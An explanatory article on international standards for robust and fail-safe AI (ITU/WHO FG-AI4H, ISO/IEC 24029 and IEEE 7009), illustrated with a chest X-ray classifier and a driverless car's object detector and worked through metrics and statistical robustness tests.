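# Standards for robust and fail-safe AI in health care and autonomous driving: ITU/WHO FG-AI4H, ISO/IEC 24029 and IEEE 7009

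## What are these three standards efforts, and what became of them?

Standards for robust and fail-safe AI set out how to test whether an AI system keeps working when conditions change, and how to build it so that its failures do little harm. By 2020, three international efforts on this were under way. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran a focus group on AI for health (FG-AI4H). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write information technology standards together, were drafting a report on the robustness of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE),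 a professional association that also publishes standards, had a project on the fail-safe design of autonomous systems. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) lists them together as "ITU/WHO FG-AI4H, ISO/IEC CD TR 24029-1, or IEEE P7009", and names medicine and autonomous driving as areas where robust and fail-safe design matters. All three have since finished their first work, though the documents they produced differ considerably in authority.

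Two invented systems illustrate the problem. The first is a neural network that reads chest X-rays in a hospital. It gives each image a score for each of several findings, including a collapsed lung, and the hospital's software sorts the queue by those scores so that a radiologist opens the urgent films first. The second is a network that detects objects for a driverless car. Many times a second, it takes in camera images and outputs a list of pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles with their positions, and the driving software plans a path around them.

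Suppose the hospital buys X-ray machines from a different manufacturer. The new images have slightly different contrast, and the network, which used to find 90 of every 100 collapsed lungs, now finds 70. This is a robustness failure, because performance has dropped due to changed circumstances even though nothing has broken. Now suppose the hospital keeps its old machines, but an image file arrives corrupted. The network produces no score, the queueing software treats the missing score as a zero, and a patient with a collapsed lung goes to the bottom of the list. This is an unsafe failure, caused by how the rest of the system handles the fault and not by the network's accuracy.

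The car can go wrong in the same two ways. A detector that works well at noon may miss a pedestrian in the glare of a low evening sun, which is a robustness failure. The car can also fail unsafely if a camera cable comes loose, the network receives black frames and returns an empty list, and the driving software treats the empty list as an empty road and holds its speed.

### Robust, fail-safe and the terms around them

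ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as the ability of an AI system "to maintain its level of performance ...". In practice, robustness means maintaining that level across a specified set of circumstances, because no system works under all of them. A camera-based detector, for example, fails in complete darkness. The range of inputs and conditions that a system is meant to handle is its domain of use. For an automated vehicle, this is usually called the operational design domain, which might be dry city streets in daylight.

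Under this definition, a system is robust if it maintains its level of performance, even if that level is low. An X-ray network that finds only 60 of 100 collapsed lungs is robust if it finds 60 on every machine in the country. ISO/IEC add in a note that their report deals mainly with changes in the input, but that they worded the definition so as not to exclude hardware failure. The loose camera cable therefore falls under both robustness and fail-safe design.

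A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The new X-ray machines and the evening sun both cause one. Ruff and colleagues name these kinds of change, in lighting and in recording devices from other manufacturers, as a difficulty for methods that learn what normal data look like and flag whatever deviates. When normal data change, such a method can raise alarms about ordinary images.

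An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those the model was trained for. For example, a technician might send an X-ray of a hand to the chest network by mistake. The network has no output for "hand", so unless something checks the image first, it returns lung scores, which may look ordinary. For the car, an OOD input might be an overturned lorry across two lanes, if the training images showed only upright lorries. An OOD input can appear alone among normal inputs, unlike a shift, which affects a whole stream of them, often mildly.

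A system is fail-safe if its design ensures that a failure leads to a state with acceptable risk. This is fairly easy for the X-ray reader. A film without a score goes to the radiologist at once, with a note that no AI reading exists, and the hospital loses some time. It is harder for the car, because switching off the driving software at 100 kilometres an hour is not safe. The car may need to be fail-operational, meaning that it keeps working after a failure, perhaps at a reduced level. For example, if one camera fails, it slows down and drives on with a second camera and radar. If it cannot continue the trip, it seeks a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is often a stop. A hard shoulder may be a suitable place to stop, but stopping in the middle lane of a tunnel may put the passengers in more danger than driving slowly to the exit.

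Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system meets its safety requirements. For the X-ray reader, it might consist of test results on every make of machine the hospital owns, records showing that every deliberately corrupted file reached a radiologist, and an argument that these tests cover the faults likely to occur. An overall accuracy figure would be one piece of that evidence. For the car, assurance would include trials in low sun and with the camera cable pulled out.

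A system can be robust or fail-safe without being both. An X-ray network that stays accurate across twenty makes of machine, noisy images and badly positioned patients would be very robust to its inputs. But if the software around it turns a missing score into a zero, a single server fault can push an urgent case to the bottom of the queue. Conversely, a car's detector might cope badly with any change of light while its monitoring software reliably notices the trouble and stops the car in a suitable place. That car is fail-safe but not robust, and on a day of broken cloud it would stop too often to make much progress.

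The word "reliably" matters in that last case because a fallback starts only after something has detected a failure. In the first case, with the new X-ray machines, the network kept producing scores of the usual form, so nothing triggered a fallback. A fail-safe design doesn't work when poor robustness goes unnoticed like this, and detecting unfamiliar inputs is meant to address the problem.

### What kind of document each effort produces

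The weight of a standards document depends first on whether its text is normative or informative. Normative text states requirements that a product either meets or fails to meet, while informative text only explains or advises.

ISO publishes both International Standards and Technical Reports. The standards provide rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities and their results. The reports, according to ISO, are meant to inform, not to specify requirements, and often contain survey data, experimental results or explanations of the state of the art. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 is a Technical Report, as the "TR" indicates, and its whole stated scope is to provide background about existing methods for assessing robustness. A carmaker can learn from it and use the methods it describes, but it contains no requirements to conform to.

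IEEE uses the word "standard" more narrowly, for documents with mandatory requirements, according to IEEE SA's *PAR Submitter Overview and Process* (2024). Its recommended practices present the procedures that IEEE prefers, and its guides suggest alternative approaches without clearly recommending one. IEEE 7009 is a standard in this sense, so anyone who claims to follow it must meet its requirements. This does not by itself mean that the law requires a company to follow it.

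A focus group at ITU works at an earlier stage than either. ITU's own standards are its Recommendations, which its permanent study groups approve under formal rules. A focus group is more independent. It chooses its own membership and working methods, so it can work faster than its parent study group. ITU explains that a focus group's products do not rank with Recommendations unless the parent group takes them through the normal approval procedure, so its work is best thought of as pre-standardisation. The health group acknowledged this in ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023), which carries a notice that it is an informative publication and that mandatory provisions are outside its scope.

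In its current rules for focus groups, ITU (2024) notes that their deliverables have been useful, but that study groups have commonly had to rework them into Recommendations because, in many cases, focus group members had no experience of developing technical specifications.

The labels that Ruff and colleagues listed in 2020 also show how far each document had got. "CD" stands for committee draft, a text circulated for study within the responsible technical committee (ISO, 2025), so "CD TR 24029-1" was the committee draft of a technical report. If a text is meant to become an International Standard, it becomes a draft International Standard (DIS) once the committee reaches consensus, and ISO's national member bodies then vote on it in a twelve-week ballot. Under ISO's voting rules, it passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote in favour and no more than a quarter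 of all votes cast are negative. A final draft (FDIS) then goes to a last yes-or-no vote. The text can still change until publication, and the cover of a DIS carries a warning not to refer to it as an International Standard.

The "P" in P7009 marks a project. IEEE gives each project a number when it receives the request for authorisation, and the published standard has the same number without the letter. Authorisation lasts four years, after which the working group must ask for an extension. Under the numbering policy that IEEE (1995) adopted and later revised, a decimal marks a project that expands on an earlier standard, as in P7009.1.

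### What became of each

ITU's Study Group 16 founded FG-AI4H in Ljubljana in July 2018 to develop a standardised framework for assessing AI methods used in diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions. Anyone could take part free of charge. Medical imaging was the leading example from the beginning. ITU's *Terms of Reference* (2018) cited systems that matched or sometimes surpassed human accuracy on certain image tasks and could in principle serve as pre-screening tools, which is roughly the job of the X-ray reader. By the time the group closed on 30 September 2023, it had produced 36 deliverables and run 24 topic groups on particular medical uses, including radiology (ITU, *Focus Group on "Artificial Intelligence for Health"*).

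The focus group's work passed to the Global Initiative on AI for Health, which ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization had launched that July, before the group closed. WHO's *Global Initiative on AI for Health* describes the initiative as a long-term institution whose broad mission includes governance, technical guidance and help for countries that want to use AI. It met in Riyadh and then, in March 2025, in Singapore. It has also produced a brief on AI in traditional medicine, as reported in Nutrition Insight's *AI for Good Global Summit*. Assessing systems such as X-ray readers, which the focus group was founded to do, is one of the initiative's many concerns.

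The ISO/IEC draft had the shortest path to publication. It came out in March 2021 as ISO/IEC TR 24029-1:2021, a 31-page document. In December 2023 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text as a European technical report (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023). Adoption widened its reach, but the report is still informative, meaning that it sets no requirements.

The series began by surveying methods and has moved towards prescribing how to use them. ISO/IEC (2023) published Part 2 that August as a full International Standard on formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a network will do. Its DIS ballot had run from July to October 2022. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a DIS in June 2026, with the vote closed. Part 1 has no normative references, whereas the draft of Part 3 treats content from other standards, including Part 2, as requirements.

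P7009 took the longest. IEEE authorised it on 15 June 2017. IEEE's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2017), the authorisation document, justified the project on the grounds that systems which keep operating after a malfunction can harm users, society and the environment, and that developers and operators needed clear technical criteria for ending a compromised operation safely. The car that drives on with black camera frames is an example of such a system. The plan was to submit a finished text for approval in October 2019. The authorisation ran out at the end of 2021, and the ballot on the draft began only in November 2023, so the project must have had at least one extension. The board approved the standard on 20 May 2024, and IEEE (2024) published it on 5 July as IEEE 7009-2024.

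IEEE 7009 may have lost part of its original scope. The scope approved in 2017 included a way of grading how safely a system fails, from weak to strong, along with tests and certification. IEEE's summary of the published standard repeats the rest of that scope almost word for word but omits the grading. The working group's chair, Wallace, describes the standard as a "requirement-based framework" in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, an introduction to the literature behind it. Wallace also notes that anyone can obtain the standard free of charge.

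The same working group has since started on an extension. IEEE's *Standard for Safety Management of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* (2024), project P7009.1, concerns how to intervene when a system in operation starts to behave anomalously. IEEE authorised the project in November 2024, and as of January 2026 it had not yet been published as a standard. Projects usually get four years, which gives the group until 2028, though P7009 itself took seven.

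## What procedure does ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 set out?

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 describes six steps for assessing the robustness of a neural network: state the robustness goals, plan the tests, conduct them, analyse the outcome, interpret it, and decide whether the system has met the objective. If it has not, the assessors return to whichever earlier step needs correcting. Vague goals in the first step leave every later result open to dispute.

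### Stating the goal

A robustness goal states how robust a system must be and in which respects. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 gives an example of a bad goal: a network must be robust "to inputs dissimilar to those on which it has been trained". Whether a network meets this goal depends on which dissimilar inputs the tester picks. The chest X-ray network might meet it if tested on films from an unfamiliar manufacturer, but would fail if tested on X-rays of hands.

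ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 corrects the goal by adding two statements. The first limits the inputs to the domain the network was built for, but allows hypothetical inputs as well as physically possible ones. For the X-ray network, this rules out films of hands but keeps chest films with a contrast that no existing machine produces. The second statement refers to a list of metrics.

The repaired goal names metrics but sets no thresholds for them, so it still can't be used to decide whether a network passes. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states earlier that a robustness property assessed statistically consists of thresholds on metrics that must hold on some test data. The hospital has to choose those thresholds. For adult chest films from every make of machine it owns, it might require that the network find a share of collapsed lungs no more than three percentage points below the share it finds on films from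 the old machines, and wrongly flag at most 5% of the other films. The radiologists and whoever is responsible for patient safety should also approve these criteria in step 1, before anyone has seen a result.

### Choosing the metrics

Suppose the hospital tests the network on 10,000 films from its old machines, and 100 of the films show a collapsed lung. The network flags a film when the film's score passes a fixed threshold. It correctly flags 90 of the 100 films that show a collapsed lung and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. A confusion matrix sets out these counts, with a row for each true class and a column for each class the network assigned.

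| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 90 true positives (TP) | 10 false negatives (FN) |
| No collapsed lung | 495 false positives (FP) | 9,405 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all films the network classified correctly, here 9,495 of 10,000, or about 95%. When a disease is rare, accuracy mostly measures performance on healthy people. A program that never flags anything would classify 9,900 of these films correctly and reach 99%.

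Suppose the hospital repeats the test with 10,000 films from the new machines, again with 100 collapsed lungs. The network detects only 70 of them. The new contrast lowers its scores overall, so false alarms also fall, to 198.

| Metric | Formula | Old machines | New machines | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 70% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 95% | 98% | 100% |
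| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 15% | 26% | undefined |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all films | 95.0% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 92.5% | 84% | 50% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)] | 0.36 | 0.42 | undefined |

The network misses twenty more patients with a collapsed lung, yet its accuracy, specificity and precision all improve. So does its Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 for completely inverted predictions to +1 for perfect ones. ISO/IEC present this coefficient as suitable for unbalanced classes, and a program that never flags anything does not score well on it. But the coefficient also rises when false alarms fall, and here that rise outweighs the effect of the missed patients. A hospital that had chosen it as the only metric would conclude that the network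 worked well on the new machines.

ISO/IEC warn against relying on a single metric for this reason, and recommend examining the confusion matrix, which shows what kinds of error the network makes. (Anyone copying their formula for the Matthews coefficient should take care, since the key printed beneath it labels the true negatives as false negatives.)

The document also covers the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. ISO/IEC recommend it where one kind of error is particularly serious, as in medical diagnosis. The area under the curve summarises performance across all thresholds, but the hospital uses only one. If the new machines lowered every score by the same amount, the curve and its area would not change, but the network would miss more patients at the old threshold. Lowering the threshold might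 be enough to fix this.

Other metrics apply to networks that estimate a quantity, a task called regression (ISO/IEC also use the word "interpolation"). Suppose a second network measures the width of the air gap beside a collapsed lung. The root mean square error is the square root of the average squared error, and the maximum error is the largest one:

maximum error = max |true value − estimate|

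If 99 of 100 estimates are off by 1 mm and the last is off by 30 mm, the root mean square error is about 3.2 mm, which looks acceptable, but the maximum error is 30 mm. The relative maximum error divides the maximum error by the width of the range over which the system operates, which gives 50% for gaps from 0 to 60 mm. ISO/IEC describe the absolute maximum error as the largest "signed difference". Taken literally, that would miss large errors in one direction, so the formula above ignores the sign.

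### From the test plan to the decision

In Step 2, the assessors choose their methods, set up the test environment and specify the data, including the edge cases. They record all this in a testing protocol, along with the planned analysis and the reasons for the tests. For what a protocol contains, ISO/IEC refer to the clinical investigation plan in ISO 14155, the standard for trials of medical devices.

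The hospital's main difficulty at this step is finding enough patients with a collapsed lung. If one film in 100 shows the condition, the hospital needs about 10,000 films from each make of machine to get 100 cases. It could save time by digitally changing the contrast of old films, but this would test only the differences that the engineers thought of. ISO/IEC note that the choice between real and synthetic data can affect robustness. They concede that no general method exists for judging whether a dataset is relevant, so the decision often depends on human judgement. The protocol should also specify which version of the network to test, because a version compressed to run on an ordinary workstation, with less precise weights, may perform differently from the original.

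Step 3 is to run the tests as planned, in the real world, in simulation or both. The hospital runs the network on the reference films from its old machines, then on the films from the new ones. In Step 4, it computes the metrics it chose in Step 1 and finds that sensitivity falls from 90% on the reference films to 70% on the new ones. ISO/IEC call such a comparison a contrastive measure. They count the system as robust if the drop from the reference set is "sufficiently low", and leave the assessors to decide how low that is. Part 3 of the series covers the statistical side of that decision.

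Step 5 is to interpret the result. The new machines may not have caused the drop. If the hospital installed them in its emergency department, for example, more of the patients may have been lying down, which makes a collapsed lung harder to see on a film. The hospital can check by running the network on films that the old machines took of patients lying down. If the network finds 90% of collapsed lungs on those too, posture is not the explanation.

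In Step 6, the hospital compares the 20-point drop with the 3 points it allowed, and the network fails. The assessors then go back to an earlier step. ISO/IEC suggest adding goals, changing the metrics, considering other aspects or planning the tests again. These all change the assessment rather than the network, so they make sense if the assessment was incomplete, for example if the hospital forgot to include its portable machines. Here, however, the engineers need to adjust the threshold or retrain the network on films from the new machines, and then test it on previously unused films.

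This return loop can also be abused. After a bad result, a manufacturer could replace sensitivity with the Matthews coefficient, run the analysis again and pass. The change would be easy to spot if others had approved the criteria in Step 1 and someone outside the company could read the protocol. But the technical report contains no requirements, so it does not oblige anyone to share the protocol.

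### Three classes of method

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 divides the methods available for Step 2 into three classes. Statistical methods measure performance on specified datasets to determine whether a system reaches a target and how much its performance changes when conditions change. The hospital's comparison of machines is a statistical method.

Formal methods prove that a mathematical property holds over a domain, so they can establish whether a system always stays within its safety bounds. For a given film, a proof might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% cannot make the system miss a film it had flagged. Part 2 of the series covers how such proofs work.

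Empirical methods rely on experiment, observation and expert judgement. They assess whether a system behaves satisfactorily in the scenario tested and continues to do so in others. ISO/IEC distinguish them from statistical methods by reproducibility. Anyone who runs the same network on the same films should get the same sensitivity, whereas two radiologists watching it in use may disagree about whether it helps them.

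According to ISO/IEC, no method in current use assesses robustness as a whole, so assessors combine several partial indicators. Test inputs are unlikely to vary enough to guarantee anything about general performance. Proofs usually need approximations, because an image has so many pixels and a network so many weights. In the hospital example, 10,000 films give a good estimate of sensitivity on those machines but may include no patient with a rare chest deformity. The brightness proof covers every small change to a film, including ones nobody would think to test, but a new manufacturer's images may differ by more than 2%. Neither the test nor the proof would reveal that radiologists have stopped looking at the flags because most are false.

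Formal methods are especially suited to assessing stability, which is whether the output stays the same when the input changes within stated limits. ISO/IEC point out that neither robustness nor stability guarantees the other. Suppose the hospital X-rays the same 100 patients with collapsed lungs twice, and the network finds 90 each time but misses ten different patients the second time. Its performance has not changed, so it is robust by this measure, but its output has changed for 20 patients.

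The opposite case would be a network that ignores faint lines. Small disturbances rarely change its output, so it is very stable. It finds large collapses well but misses small ones because their edges are faint lines. If the hospital starts using it in a follow-up clinic where most collapses are small, its sensitivity drops sharply, so it is not robust to that change.

ISO/IEC nevertheless call stability "a strong indicator for robustness", because it makes the outcome more predictable. This is convincing for changes that don't affect the correct answer, such as a little noise added to a film, but less so when a small change in the image changes the diagnosis, because a network whose output stays the same is then wrong.

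### Field trials, a posteriori testing and benchmarking

The document covers three empirical methods, including field trials. ISO/IEC define a field trial as a test of a new system in the actual situations for which it is intended, possibly with a restricted group of users. A situation includes the environment and how people use the system. GOST R's *Информационные технологии (ИТ). Интеллект искусственный. Оценка робастности нейронных сетей* (2022), the Russian edition, reproduces the bibliography, which cites trials from many fields. Beede and colleagues (2020) evaluated a deep learning system in clinics that used it to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Burke and Dunne (2008) field-tested six systems that advise Irish wheat growers when to spray fungicide. Other entries concern automated border control at Stansted Airport, a robot at a train station and the British government's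 code of practice for testing driverless cars.

A field trial of the X-ray network might run for a month in one department with five radiologists. It could reveal problems that tests on stored films would miss, such as images arriving too late to affect the queue. It would also show how staff react when about 85 of every 100 flags are false alarms (a precision of 15%).

But a field trial is a poor way to measure sensitivity for a rare condition. At 100 films a day, the department would see about 30 collapsed lungs in the month. A network with 90% sensitivity would find 27 of them on average, and one with 80% would find 24. Chance alone can easily produce a difference of three, so the hospital still needs its 10,000 stored films.

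In a posteriori testing, people judge the outputs after the system has produced them, instead of comparing them with an answer key prepared beforehand. This is useful when no complete key can exist. Machine translation is the standard case, because a sentence can have many good translations. The bibliography that GOST R reproduces includes Van Slype's 1979 critical study of ways to evaluate translation quality, written for the European Commission.

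At the hospital, a panel of radiologists could review films that the network has already sorted. They would have to include a sample of unflagged films, because reviewing only flagged ones can reveal false alarms but not missed patients. They should judge each film before seeing the network's score, which might otherwise influence them.

The panel's own judgements need checking too. One of the measures that ISO/IEC list for this is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two people for the agreement expected by chance:

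κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each person assigned labels independently at their usual rate. Suppose two radiologists agree on 96 of 100 films, and each reports a collapsed lung on five. They would agree on 90.5% of films by chance, since both call most films normal. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.58, much lower than the observed agreement of 0.96.

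Benchmarking compares several systems on the same task. Examples in the bibliography include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's face recognition vendor tests and grand-challenge.org, a site for competitions in medical image analysis. A hospital choosing between three X-ray networks could run all of them on the same films. If the films and the metric are fixed, the comparison is as reproducible as any statistical test, so the two classes are not sharply distinct.

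The bibliography that GOST R reproduces also includes *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care*, a 2018 paper by Maier-Hein and colleagues. One reason for caution about such benchmarks is the choice of metric. In the example above, the program that never flags anything would rank first in a competition judged by accuracy and last in one judged by sensitivity.

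### Limits of the document and work on generative models

Two hospitals could follow all six steps of TR 24029-1 with the same network and the same films and reach opposite decisions, because one tolerates a 3-point drop in sensitivity and the other a 25-point drop. ISO/IEC accept this variation because they think different organisations and situations need different goals and metrics. A buyer who hears that a network has undergone this procedure should therefore ask which goal it met and on what data.

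A pass also means little outside the circumstances named in the goal, even though the definition of robustness covers any circumstances. Adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a network fail, are a particular difficulty. ISO/IEC describe the resulting errors as inherent in deep neural networks and hard to fix, with only partly effective remedies. They add that a system can signal a problem when it meets a pattern that testing has already exposed. This helps with known patterns, but an attacker can look for new ones.

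The metrics in ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 suit classification and regression. Specialised metrics for other tasks are out of scope, including intersection over union, which measures how well a detected object's outline overlaps with the true one. The driverless car's pedestrian detector therefore needs a metric from elsewhere.

Generative models, which produce new text or images, are even harder to fit into this scheme. Two correct radiology reports may share few words, while "a collapsed lung" and "no collapsed lung" differ by only one. A score based on matching words could therefore rate a dangerous error above a harmless change of phrasing. Stability is also harder to define, since the wording can change while the meaning stays the same.

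SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee for AI, has begun to address generative models, mostly outside the 24029 series, starting with definitions. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025) is a draft amendment that adds terms such as "generative AI system" to the existing vocabulary standard. According to ISO, voting had closed by June 2026, but the amendment was still under development. BSI's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2025) is the British draft of a similar amendment to another standard.

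Part 2 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025) reached the publication stage in August 2025. It describes testing techniques for AI systems in general and how to use AI metrics with them. In September 2025 ISO/IEC started work on Part 8, which covers generative systems that take a text prompt and return text. Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore* (2026) attributes the proposal to Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority.

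Part 8 is to contain both requirements and guidance. Its methods include red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. According to ISO/IEC, as of June 2026 it had only a working group draft, with no text out for a vote by national bodies. Its scope covers the quality of such systems, including safety, but is limited to those that take text as input and produce text as output, so it would exclude a model that writes a report from an X-ray image.

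In May 2024, ISO/IEC received a preliminary proposal for a Part 5 of the 24029 series, on applying the methodology to other kinds of AI algorithm. This would not necessarily help with generative models. Most of them are neural networks, which the series title already covers, but they lack suitable metrics and test procedures.

No revision of Part 1 appears to be under way. In July 2026, ISO/IEC still listed the 2021 first edition as current, with no successor. But ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), which specifies how to measure several of the same things, has been marked for revision since May 2024.

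## How is robustness tested on data, and what does a pass show?

ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, the third part of the series, sets out how to assess robustness by running a network on data and measuring the results. The 16-page text dates from December 2025. Unlike Part 1, it contains requirements, so developers will be able to claim conformity once it becomes a standard. The vote by ISO/IEC members closed on 28 April 2026, but the text had not become a standard by that autumn. The ISO/IEC catalogue lists the project as under development, and a European directory of standards still listed the text as a draft in September, so details may change.

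### In-domain and out-of-distribution robustness

ISO/IEC describe a domain of use as a set of attributes with limits. For the chest X-ray network, these might be adult patients, frontal films and a list of X-ray machines. In-domain robustness is how well the network performs under unusual conditions inside those limits, such as a noisy film or a patient with a pacemaker. OOD robustness is how it behaves outside them, such as on films of children.

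The draft's example is a speech recogniser for German as people speak it in Germany. Its domain includes background voices, cheap microphones and technical terms borrowed from English, but not Austrian German. A developer may still test on Austrian speakers, without claiming that the product suits them, so that users know what to expect.

OOD robustness also covers changes in the proportions of familiar kinds of data. Suppose the recogniser gets 95% of women's sentences right and 85% of men's. It scores 90% when tested on equal numbers of each, but 87% in use if 80% of the speakers are men.

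The boundary between in-domain and OOD robustness is blurred. ISO/IEC count differently distributed data as OOD in one passage but discuss distribution shift under in-domain robustness in another. The hospital's new X-ray machines could fall under either, depending in practice on whether the developer's list of machines includes them. A developer who writes a short list can describe a failure on any other machine as outside the intended domain.

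Before testing, the developer has to define and document the domain, the kind of robustness in question, and the unusual conditions or alternative domains that the test will cover. Some methods also need a statement of how the network should respond to a perturbation. ISO/IEC offer four ways to write one:

- Stability means that the output does not change.
- Sensitivity means that the output or the network's confidence may change, but only within set limits. (This differs from the medical sense used above.)
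- Relevance concerns whether the network relies on acceptable parts of the input. A person has to judge this one image at a time, so the findings are hard to generalise.
- Reachability concerns whether a system that acts on its own outputs can end up in a particular state, such as a car drifting out of its lane. Testing it takes whole sequences of inputs, and random sampling can easily miss the rare sequence that ends badly.

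A system can also be robust because a person takes over when conditions become unsuitable. In that case the test measures how well the system detects those conditions.

### Duties over the life of a system

The draft attaches duties to each stage of a system's life. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Stage | The developer shall | The developer should |
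|---|---|---|
| Inception | document robustness objectives, metrics and thresholds, and justify the thresholds | describe the expected perturbations and their intensity |
| Design and development | describe the data, and set new thresholds if new risks appear | |
| Verification and validation | test each part of the domain against its threshold, with perturbations singly where possible and in meaningful combinations | keep the content of test data independent of the training data |
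| Deployment | | check that new hardware or less precise arithmetic has not broken a threshold |
| Operation | regularly collect representative data and retest against the same thresholds | |
| Continuous learning, if any | test the updated network on both old and new data, and keep the results | |
| Re-evaluation | repeat the earlier tests and document how the network and its domain have changed | use data that represent the domain as it is now |
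| Retirement | | make a final assessment, which can inform the design of a successor |

ISO/IEC recommend working from the top down at the inception stage. A carmaker, for example, would divide the driving environment into weather, lighting and road conditions, then derive perturbations from each. Later, developers can work from the bottom up, using failures in the field to find perturbations they had not listed.

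Retesting in operation is probably the most demanding duty. Under the draft, the developer's risk assessment determines how often to retest, with more frequent tests for riskier uses. But at 100 films a day, the department in the earlier example would need 100 days to collect 100 films showing a collapsed lung, and a radiologist would have to label all 10,000 films. A problem that began the day after one test could go unnoticed for more than three months.

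Monitoring unlabelled images for signs of change is much quicker, but it does not measure accuracy. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) tested two public chest X-ray networks under 30 artificial image conditions, including changes in contrast, blur and noise. An alarm based on the networks' internal representation of the images went off in 97% of cases, and one based on their output scores in 52%. Six further tests altered the representation but left every output effectively unchanged, and the representation-based alarm went off in all six. Such an alarm can be a reason to collect labelled films early, but it is not evidence that the network has become less accurate.

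### Measuring a drop in performance

The simplest method in the draft is the contrastive measure described in Part 1. The developer must set a threshold for the drop beforehand, and the network counts as robust in that respect if the measured drop is below the threshold.

Suppose the X-ray network correctly classifies 940 of 1,000 reference images and 905 of 1,000 images from another scanner. Accuracy falls by 3.5 points, from 94.0% to 90.5%. The threshold was 5 points, so the network passes.

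Another 2,000 images would have given a slightly different drop. For two separate sets, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂] = √[(0.94 × 0.06)/1,000 + (0.905 × 0.095)/1,000] ≈ 0.012

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured drop, so it runs from about 1.2 to 5.8 points. The measured drop passes, but the true drop could still be above 5 points. A network whose true accuracy falls by 6 points, from 94% to 88%, would pass this test about one time in five.

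A cautious developer could require the whole confidence interval to lie below the threshold. If the measured drop stayed at 3.5 points, that would take about 2,400 images in each set. The draft does not require this and compares only the measured drop with the threshold. It mentions confidence intervals only once, in an example about retraining a network on resampled data.

### Counting failures under a defined perturbation

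When developers understand a perturbation well enough to generate it, they can apply it many times and count the failures. ISO/IEC take their examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. A tester can swap two neighbouring letters in a sentence, or add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check whether the output changes. If the software rates the mood of a text, the tester can add a cheerful phrase and check that the software's confidence in a positive mood does not fall by more than a set amount.

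Tests like these compare the software's output on the altered text with its output on the original, so they don't require known correct answers. They therefore take little work to prepare, but software that gives the same wrong output both times also passes.

The developer again sets a threshold in advance, this time for the share of tests that fail. For a serious failure the acceptable share may be tiny, and then the number of tests matters a great deal. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing such a run is the solution of

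(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

A large test set may contain far fewer independent tests than its size suggests. A car's camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a detector that handles one will usually handle the next. Adding 30 patterns of noise to each of a thousand X-rays does not produce 30,000 independent tests either, because the added images show how the system handles noise but reveal rather little about how it handles different patients.

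### Estimating rare failures and comparing networks

For a failure rate of one in a billion, the same rule requires three billion tests. Another method in the draft, called statistical reliability engineering, estimates the probability that a random perturbation will cause a failure. Some versions save effort by directing the sampling towards failures.

One such technique is multi-level splitting. Suppose the network flags a film with a score well above its threshold. The tester makes many copies of the film with random noise added and keeps the tenth whose scores are closest to the threshold. They then use these to generate new noisy copies that score at least as close, and again keep the closest tenth. If the scores reach the threshold after six rounds, the estimated probability of failure is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. This takes thousands of runs instead of millions.

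The developer then compares the estimate with a critical probability set beforehand. The estimate applies only to the kind of noise the tester sampled, so a one-in-a-million result for random pixel noise does not apply to a new scanner. ISO/IEC add that these methods can find actual examples of failure but, unlike some formal proofs, give no guarantee.

The draft places two measures of uncertainty in the same class. Shannon entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is low when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network repeatedly on one input, with different parts switched off at random, and measures how much the answers vary. ISO/IEC treat low values of either as signs of robustness. This seems too generous, because a network can be confidently and consistently wrong about an unfamiliar medical image.

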